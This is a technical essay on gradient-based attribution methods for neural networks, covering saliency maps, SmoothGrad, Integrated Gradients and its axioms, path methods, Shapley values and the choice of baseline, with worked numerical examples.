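# Do gradient-based attributions show what contributes to a model's output?

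## What gradient attributions compute and what "contribution" can mean

Attribution methods take one output of a neural network and give each part of the input a score, called its *attribution*, for its role in that output. In an image classifier, the parts are pixels. In a text model, they are words or pieces of words, and in a sales forecast they might be last week's sales and whether a product was on promotion. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. These methods are popular largely because derivatives take little computation. One forward and one backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every input, whereas testing the inputs one by one takes a separate run for each.

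People usually read the scores as contributions, taking the bright pixels in a heatmap to be the reason the network chose its label. Some of them act on that reading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) computes attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and suggests that specialists might use them to decide borderline cases. It also reports a design fault in a chemistry network, found when atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026), a grocery retailer deciding how much to order wants to know whether a high forecast comes from a promotion, a trend or the weekly cycle. An overview, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), lists feature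 selection, model editing and regulation as further uses. It also covers gradient scores for components inside a network, such as attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping an internal activation.

### How the scores are made

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "gazelle", and reports the class with the highest score. If S is one of these scores, the partial derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which S changes when input value xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and the other values stay fixed. If the derivative is 3, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises S by about 0.03. The *input gradient* is the vector of these derivatives, computed at a particular image.

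*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displays this vector as an image, called a saliency map. The paper starts with a linear model, S = w·x + b, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest across the colour channels). The network was trained only on image labels, yet boxes drawn from its maps had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the winner's error was 29.9%. The maps therefore carry information about where the object is, but that is weaker than showing what produced the score, since the linear approximation holds only near the image.

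*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the input's value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear model this is wᵢxᵢ, the term that the input adds to the sum. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accept in *SmoothGrad* that the product makes sense for measuring contributions to a total, but they point out that if 0 stands for black, every pixel of a black ball on a white background scores zero, however much the classifier depends on the ball.

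Their own method, SmoothGrad, is a response to the speckled look of raw gradient maps. They moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and plotted the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The derivatives swung sharply, though the model classified every image on the path correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at a single point, and approximated it by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the gradients of the noisy copies:

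SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 copies changed them little. These judgments were made by eye because there was no correct map to compare with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses much the same procedure and leaves open whether the speckle comes from the model or from the method.

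*Integrated Gradients* (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, draws on more than the neighbourhood of the input. The user first picks a *baseline* x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features: a black image, say, or for text an embedding vector of zeros. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each average by the distance that input has moved:

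IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the true value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called *completeness*, and it is one of the axioms the paper uses to justify the method.

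### Three meanings of contribution

Someone who asks what a feature contributed to an output could reasonably want any of three numbers.

One is local *sensitivity*, which is how much the output would change if the feature moved slightly. The input gradient measures this, but a feature with a large gradient may account for little of the output. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) blurs this distinction in a single sentence, describing a pixel with a large gradient both as one where a small change would most change the prediction and as one the network is "looking at". Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose capital in ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10,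 so the next dollar should go into x₂. But if the investor put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from x₁. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for text, where a model can be sensitive to a position in a sentence even if the word there mattered little.

Another is the *replacement effect*, which is the change in the output when someone sets the feature to a stated other value, holds the rest fixed and runs the model again. This is causal contribution in the ordinary sense, since it is the measured result of intervening on the input. A gradient can estimate this effect, but measuring it requires the second run. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish such effects from attribution, which they define as splitting a single prediction into parts. They call confusing the two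 a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

The remaining meaning of "contribution" is a *share of a difference*. The attributions give each feature part of the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines contribution this way, and IG computes shares of this kind. The shares must add up to the whole difference, which replacement effects need not do. The shares also depend on a rule for splitting whatever the features produce jointly, and no experiment on the model can settle which rule is right.

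In a linear model with a zero baseline, wᵢxᵢ is the gradient times input, the effect of setting the feature to zero, and the IG score. Ancona and colleagues prove that these methods agree when the model behaves linearly. This may be why people easily confuse a feature's replacement effect with its share of the output, since the two are equal in the linear case, which people usually learn first.

### Two functions small enough to check by hand

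*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) uses the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (5, 1000), where the output is 5,000. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 1,000, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, or 5. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 5,000 for both inputs. Setting either input to zero makes the product zero, so each replacement effect is also 5,000. IG with a baseline of zero averages each derivative over the points (5α, 1000α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1000α, which averages 500, and 500 times 5 is 2,500. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 5α, which averages 2.5, and 2.5 times 1,000 is also 2,500.

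The other function is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues use it to show *saturation*, the flattening of an output that has already responded to a feature. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Between 0 and 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. IG multiplies this average by the change in x to get 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

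| Quantity | Product, x₁ = 5 | Product, x₂ = 1000 | Saturated function, x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| IG from a zero baseline | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Effect of setting the input to zero | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

All the numbers for the product are correct, but they measure different things. The output is 200 times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, while the two inputs have equal scores in the other rows. The replacement effects sum to 10,000, twice the output, because removing either input alone removes the full 5,000. Treating these effects as shares of the output would therefore count it twice. Using the IG scores to predict the effect of setting an input to zero would give half the actual change.

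Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that x₂ "in reality" contributes more than x₁. Nothing in the table supports this when the reference value is zero. A reference value of 1 does favour x₂, because changing x₁ to 1 lowers the output by 4,000, while changing x₂ to 1 lowers it by 4,995. The claim therefore needs a stated reference value before it can be true or false.

A formula from Ancona and colleagues shows that zeroing an input changes the output by that input's value times an average derivative. IG and gradient times input also multiply the input's value by a derivative, but the three methods take the derivative at different points. Zeroing averages it over points where only that input moves, IG averages it over points where all inputs move together, and gradient times input uses the end point alone. In the product, the derivative for x₁ stays at 1,000 if x₂ is held at 1,000, but grows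 from 0 to 1,000 if both inputs move together.

Measured differences can add up if they are taken in sequence. Kechyn starts from an input with every feature at its baseline, reveals groups of features in a fixed order and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. The credits sum to the forecast minus the baseline forecast, and each is a real difference between two runs. But the order determines how the joint effect is split. On the product function, this procedure would give nothing to whichever input came first and 5,000 to the other.

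Saturation is the more familiar complaint against plain gradients, and it is easy to overstate. At x = 2 the gradient of 0 is correct for small changes, because lowering x to 1.5 does not change the output. But it does not follow that x had no part in producing the output of 1. SmoothGrad helps only if its noise moves some copies of the input below x = 1, where the gradient is nonzero. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the range from 0 to 2, only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million would land there.

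### Faithfulness, plausibility and truth about the world

*Faithfulness* is how well an attribution matches what the model does, measured against a stated intervention or test. The choice of test matters because the IG score of 2,500 is exact as a share along the straight line but only half the effect of zeroing. There is no agreed general standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, described faithfulness as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process and found that papers tested for it inconsistently. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, still saw no consensus on what makes an explanation correct. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any summary of a complicated model loses something and anyone determined to find a counterexample will find one.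 That seems right for gradient scores, which can work well for one model or one region of inputs and badly for another.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that misrepresents how the model made the prediction. They think this may be the worst case of all. They also invent a heatmap for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this heatmap because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. Similarly, a saliency map that highlights the gazelle matches where a person would look, but the network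 may have used the grass.

A faithful attribution shows what the model relies on, which may differ from what causes the outcome in the world. When Kechyn's method gives promotions a large score, the forecasting model relies on the promotion signal, but Kechyn states explicitly that this does not show that promotions cause sales. Even high accuracy does not guarantee that a model uses the right features. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a model can label every example in a dataset correctly without having learned the features its designers intended. An attribution that reveals the unintended features such a model uses is faithful, even if it is useless for understanding the subject matter.

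The meaning of "contribution" that matters to a user depends on the decision they face. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. The first version breaks the correlations between features and credits only those the model uses, while the second follows the correlations and can credit a feature the model doesn't use. For simulated loan applicants, setting the top-ranked features to their average values lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster with the first version's ranking than with the second's. In a test on gene data with an artificial drug response built from 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version recovered more of the 40. A rejected applicant has to deal with the bank's model as it is, whereas a biologist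 choosing genes for the next experiment has little reason to care which of several correlated genes one model picked.

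## What the axioms behind Integrated Gradients guarantee

IG divides a difference in output among the features, and running the model cannot show which division is right. Sundararajan and colleagues met a related problem when they looked for ways to test attribution methods. If altering the highlighted pixels barely changes the score, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. They could think of no test that told these cases apart, so they listed properties they thought any reasonable attribution should have, called them axioms, and looked for a method that had them. People can reject these axioms without making a mathematical error.

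### The six axioms

Let Aᵢ(x, x′, F) be the score of feature i for output F, input x and baseline x′.

- *Sensitivity (a)*: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. If xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) ≠ 0.
- *Sensitivity (b)*, also called dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero. If ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = 0.
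- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, whatever their internal structure. If F(z) = G(z) for every z, then A(x, x′, F) = A(x, x′, G).
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. A(x, x′, aF + bG) = aA(x, x′, F) + bA(x, x′, G).
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference in output. Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′).
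- *Symmetry preservation*: if swapping features i and j never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. If xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ for such a function, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness mainly for models whose output people use as a quantity, such as an estimated insurance premium. They want implementation invariance because training from different starting points can produce different parameters for the same function, and they do not want this difference to change the explanation.

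### Methods that break them

The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a) because it is zero where the output has saturated, as it is for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. It also breaks completeness, but it satisfies the other four axioms.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid this fault. Both start from the output and pass its score back through the network one layer at a time. DeepLIFT replaces each derivative with a ratio of finite changes, comparing a unit's activation now with its activation at the baseline, and a large step does not get stuck on a flat stretch. The scores also add up. Sarpong and Commey list the rules that ensure this: LRP conserves the total from layer to layer, and DeepLIFT's scores sum to the difference from the baseline output. What both methods lose is implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with two small networks:

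f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

f and g are the same function, because the expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At (3, 1) the output is 1. From a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. In g, ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, a ratio of 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise by 1, a ratio of 1, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so x₁ gets 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5.

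Derivatives avoid this problem because the chain rule combines the derivatives of the intermediate steps into the same overall derivative, however the function is split. Ratios of finite changes also multiply correctly along a single chain of units, although the formula in the paper suggests otherwise. They give the wrong result when a unit combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU does here.

Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, do worse on f. With x₁ fixed above 1, raising x₂ from 0 to x₁ − 1 steadily lowers the output. Both methods still give x₂ a score of zero, because they discard negative signals when backpropagating through a ReLU.

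### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from ordinary calculus. Let γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) be the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, and let φ(α) = F(γ(α)) be the output there. The chain rule gives

dφ/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This equals F(x) − F(x′). On the right, the integral of each term is IGᵢ, so the scores sum to the difference in output.

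The original paper assumed only that F is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this assumption is too weak to guarantee completeness. For example, Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 rather than 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, which include common networks, provided that F has derivatives at almost every point of the path.

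That condition can fail. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Neither partial derivative exists anywhere on this path, because x₁ = x₂ throughout, so IG is undefined. They also prove that when a ReLU network is non-differentiable only at isolated points on the path, its IG is the limit of IG on smoothed copies of the network, so those points cause no problem.

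Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity (a) as a consequence of completeness. This holds for IG because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives every unchanged feature a score of zero, so the one feature that changed receives the whole difference in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that it need not hold for other complete methods. If a path moves an unchanged feature away from its starting value and back, that feature can receive a nonzero score.

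### Path methods and the sharing of costs

Nothing in the derivation needs a straight line. Any smooth path γ from x′ to x gives a *path method*, with scores

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ] × (dγᵢ/dα) dα

As long as the path does not depend on the model, these scores satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. Symmetry depends on the path, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also notes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes a causal structure among the features as an additional input. It keeps most of the axioms, but some of these require added conditions on that structure.

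Lerma and Lucas show geometrically how much the path matters. For F = x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the unit square, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always sum to 1, so every path satisfies completeness. The straight line gives each feature ½, while a path that first raises x₁ and then x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

Economists developed this mathematics to divide shared costs. In a cost-sharing problem, F(x) is the cost of a project that meets the participants' demands x. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed increasing all demands proportionally from zero and charging each participant for the marginal cost of their own demand along the way. Their formula is IG with a zero baseline. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that, when costs never fall as demand rises and charges are never negative, the only methods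 satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are averages of path methods whose paths are ones along which no demand ever decreases.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to networks and claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They also claimed that IG is the only one of these methods that preserves symmetry. To argue for the symmetry claim, they suppose that xᵢ is ahead of xⱼ along some stretch of a path. One can then build a symmetric function that changes only along that stretch, where it equals a product like the one in the unit square. The feature that lags behind gets the larger score, although the two play identical roles in the function.

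"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" notes that if a method may average over several paths, the Shapley value also satisfies all the axioms. It averages over one path for each order of adding the features.

### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

Both claims are false as stated. Lundstrom et al. (2022) found that Friedman's theorem does not apply to networks, because a network's output can fall as an input rises and attributions can be negative. Their counterexample is a method that integrates gradients along a path that doubles back. It satisfies all four axioms but assigns a negative score on a function that never decreases, which no average over forward-moving paths can do.

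They repair this with another axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that if moving features from baseline to input never lowers the output, no feature gets a negative score. When this axiom replaces implementation invariance, the only methods left are averages over forward-moving paths. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make F non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to subtract the added part. The result holds for smooth functions and extends, with conditions on the paths, to networks with ReLU and max units. The axioms still allow a family of methods that includes the Shapley value.

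The symmetry claim fails because the axiom applies only when two features have equal values and equal baselines. In all other cases the path may bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in the preprint of their later journal paper, write down such a path for inputs between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

For F = x₁x₂ at (1, ½) with a zero baseline, the counterexample uses a path where x₁ moves as t and x₂ as ½t^(1/4). It gives x₁ a score of 0.4 and x₂ a score of 0.1, whereas IG gives each 0.25. Both methods satisfy all six axioms. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a practical method that adapts its path to reduce noise, has also been proved to preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas, who found the gap, call their own counterexample artificial and would keep the straight line unless another path can be justified. That is sensible, but it makes simplicity the reason for choosing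 IG, since the six axioms don't rule out other methods.

In the journal version, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add axioms that do force the path to be straight. One is *affine scale invariance*, which requires that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change its score. The bent path above violates this axiom. If x₂ is recorded in units half as large, so that ½ becomes 1, and the model is adjusted to give the same outputs, the scores change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each. Scale invariance requires the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline. Symmetry requires it to be straight between the all-zeros and all-ones points, so it must be straight for every other input and baseline too. Among methods that use a single forward-moving path, IG is therefore the only one that satisfies both axioms.

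Their other characterisations do not start by assuming a path. In one, IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and *proportionality*. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's score is proportional to its size. They concede that this suits investors sharing a return better than it suits machine learning. Another characterisation combines completeness, dummy and linearity with *symmetric monotonicity*, which requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its score per unit of change is not higher either. IG is the only method that satisfies these axioms for smooth functions, and the same holds for ReLU networks with a version of the axioms adapted to kinks.

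These theorems are sound, but each extra axiom is a preference about how to split the output. Their authors think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best, and expect that other reasonable axioms would rule out IG.

### Attributions between layers

Another argument for the straight line applies inside a network. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers how much of an activation in one layer to attribute to each activation in the layer before. A layer's activations form a vector, and the choice of axes for describing it is partly arbitrary, so the post requires attributions to be consistent under rotation. If the axes are rotated so that the activation vector lies along the first one, the first component should get the whole score, because the others are zero.

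Suppose the vector is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero. The straight path stays on the rotated first axis. A path through (1, 0) leaves that axis and comes back, so the component along the other rotated axis can receive a nonzero score even though it is zero at both ends. Apollo Research concludes that IG is the only method that satisfies this requirement along with implementation invariance, completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity. But the proof sketch relies on Friedman's theorem, so it needs the same repair as the original claim. The argument is also weaker for pixels or sales figures, where each coordinate has its own meaning. Apollo Research leaves the choice of baseline open.

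A commenter on the post objected to completeness itself and doubted that any sensible method could satisfy it. The reply was that scores hardly count as attributions if they don't have to add up to some fixed total. The disagreement matters for replacement effects because completeness is the axiom that IG satisfies and they don't.

### The smaller of two inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on F = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline. The output is 1. Along the straight path the inputs are (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller. The derivative is therefore 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so IG gives (1, 0).

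The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can switch on. If x₁ switches on first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and x₂ gets the credit for then raising it to 1. In the other order x₁ gets the credit, so each input receives ½ on average.

| Quantity for min(x₁, x₂) | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 |
| IG from a zero baseline | 1 | 0 |
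| Shapley value from a zero baseline | ½ | ½ |
| Fall in output when the input is set to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in output when the input is halved | ½ | 0 |

IG gives x₂ a score of zero, even though setting x₂ to zero removes the whole output. This breaks no axiom. Sensitivity (a) does not apply, because both inputs differ from the baseline. Sensitivity (b) requires a zero for features that never matter, but it also allows a zero for features that sometimes do. IG's score does match the effect of halving x₂, which leaves the output unchanged. The scores can also change abruptly. IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01), but (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99). Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that on networks with ReLU or max units, there may be no limit on how fast IG changes as the input changes.

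Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They object more firmly to the Shapley value on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are far too many orderings to run them all. IG needs a few hundred gradient computations at most. Computing the Shapley value also means running the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in its training data.

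On F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), again with a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but which split is better depends on the question. Raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x₂ by 1% multiplies it by only 1.01, and IG's split reflects this difference. The Shapley value's equal split reflects the fact that setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

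The Shapley value also has a uniqueness theorem. Sarpong and Commey explain that, for features that are either present or absent, it is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) take this as strong theoretical support for the Shapley value's faithfulness. The min function gives a reason to doubt that inference. IG is also unique under a reasonable list of axioms, but the two methods disagree on the min function, and neither reproduces the effect of setting an input to zero.

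### What follows for replacement effects

The replacement effect Rᵢ, the fall in output when feature i alone returns to its baseline value, satisfies all of the six axioms except completeness. It depends only on the function, so it satisfies implementation invariance. It is zero for a feature that never matters and nonzero when one feature accounts for the whole difference. It is also linear in F, treats symmetric features alike, and satisfies scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Completeness fails for the min function, where the two effects sum to 2 but the output is 1. Deng and colleagues count this measurement, known as occlusion, as a special case of an individual causal effect. Measuring causal effects therefore doesn't require completeness, and requiring it means accepting scores that are sometimes not the effects of any single replacement.

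The axioms tie IG to replacement effects in some cases. When the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's score is exactly its replacement effect. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the function is x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (1, 0), so IG gives x₂ a score of 1, the whole change in output. When all the features are replaced with their baseline values at once, the output changes by the sum of the scores.

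The two also agree whenever the model is additive, F = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, even if each fᵢ is highly nonlinear. Linearity means that each term can be attributed separately, sensitivity (b) means that the term fᵢ gives a score only to xᵢ, and completeness means that this score is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), which is the replacement effect. The same reasoning applies to the Shapley value and every other method with these three properties. These methods can disagree only when features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

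When features interact, even the sign of a score can mislead. Take F = 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, where the output is −1. IG and the Shapley value both give x₁ a score of +0.5 and x₂ a score of −1.5. The positive score suggests that x₁ pushes the output up, but setting x₁ to zero raises the output from −1 to 0.

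## How the baseline, the path and correlated inputs change the answer

IG divides the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline among the features, so changing the baseline changes which difference the scores explain. For example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ has an output of 3 at the input (0, 1). The derivatives are 2 and 3 everywhere, so each IG score is the derivative times the feature's difference from its baseline value.

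- From the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0, the scores are (0, 3).
- From (1, 1), where the output is 5, they are (−2, 0).
- From (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 2.5, they are (−1, 1.5).

The scores sum to 3, −2 and 0.5, which are the three differences in output. x₂ accounts for the whole difference in the first case and none of it in the second. Interactions and saturation can't explain this change, because the model has neither, and every score equals the effect of replacing that input with its baseline value. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 3, while setting it to 1, the value it already has, does nothing. The contribution of x₂ is therefore undefined until an alternative value is specified.

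### Features that match the baseline

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the IG formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the gradient accumulated along the path. When a pixel equals its baseline value, the distance is zero, so the score is zero however large the gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a photograph of a killer whale whose black parts get no attribution for the label "killer whale". It also describes a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient with a level of 0 would be dying, yet a zero baseline gives blood sugar a score of 0.

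When a feature's value and its baseline are both 0, an attribution of zero correctly describes the effect of replacement, because replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing. But it is a mistake to treat a blood sugar of 0 as "no information about blood sugar". Sundararajan and colleagues want missing features to score zero, which is sensible if the baseline value represents absence. In a photograph, a black baseline may not represent absence, because black is often part of the object.

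### What each baseline assumes

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a fixed baseline with a near-zero score and no signal. Requiring no signal rules out images altered slightly to fool the network, since traces of the alteration would appear in the attributions. For text they prefer the all-zero embedding, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. A zero baseline can also make it unnecessary to integrate along the path. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that if multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, as in a ReLU network without bias terms, IG from zero equals gradient times input. In that case the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input.

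Other baseline images also involve assumptions. A blurred copy of the input gives low scores to smooth regions because blurring barely changes them. The image farthest from the input in pixel values avoids zero scores, but Sturmfels and colleagues point out that it carries a lot of information about the original.

Expected Gradients averages the IG scores over many baselines, usually training examples, so its scores explain why the output differs from the average output over the data. A feature's score therefore depends on how rare its value is. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss f = x₁ + x₂, where each input is either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ is 2 in 10%, their averages are 1.9 and 1.1. The scores at (2, 2) are then 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the inputs identically. Some researchers consider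 this a failure of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues accept it because the unusual value explains more of the difference from the average.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution* that baselines should not all be weighted equally. They give a baseline more weight if masking a few of the features ranked highest using that baseline sharply lowers the model's score, and they report gains of 10–35% over Expected Gradients on their main metrics. But masking sets features "to zero or a neutral value", so the weights still depend on a fixed reference.

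A third approach picks the baseline by the model's prediction. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) uses an input that leaves the classifier as uncertain as possible. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) uses the prediction one would make knowing nothing about the case, which is the average outcome or the overall class frequencies. For a disease that affects 1 patient in 100, Tan's neutral prediction is 50% and Hentschel's is 1%.

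Many inputs can produce the same neutral prediction, so Hentschel averages IG over real examples whose predictions are close to it. The test case is f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with both features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input (0, 0) is only 1. Hentschel's formulas give these scores at the input (3, 0), where the output is 4:

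| Baseline | Difference explained | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All the data, averaged | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inputs with a prediction of 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2.44 | −0.44 |

x₂ is at its overall average, so the first two baselines give it zero. Among inputs with a prediction of 2, however, x₂ averages 0.44, and this input falls short of that. The neutral baseline has a practical advantage too: in this example, Expected Gradients needs about 3.8 times as many sampled baselines for the same precision. Hentschel calls the gaps between the rows biases, but they are biases only for someone asking the neutral question. Hentschel accepts that a rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with accepted applications, which calls for another set of baselines.

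The baseline can also be learned separately for each image. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) first adjust the network's weights one step in the direction that most worsens its answer on the image. They then search for a baseline, a slightly altered version of the image on which the original network gives the same output as the adjusted network gives on the unaltered image. This avoids assumptions about colour or texture, but a baseline made by optimising a small change to lower the network's confidence is close to the kind that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against.

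### How much the choice matters in tests

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 images that an Inception V4 network classified correctly. They ranked the pixels by score, replaced the top ones and measured how fast the output for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from training data or uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, as one would expect if a baseline does best when it and the test represent missing pixels in the same way. When the test replaced a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random scores.

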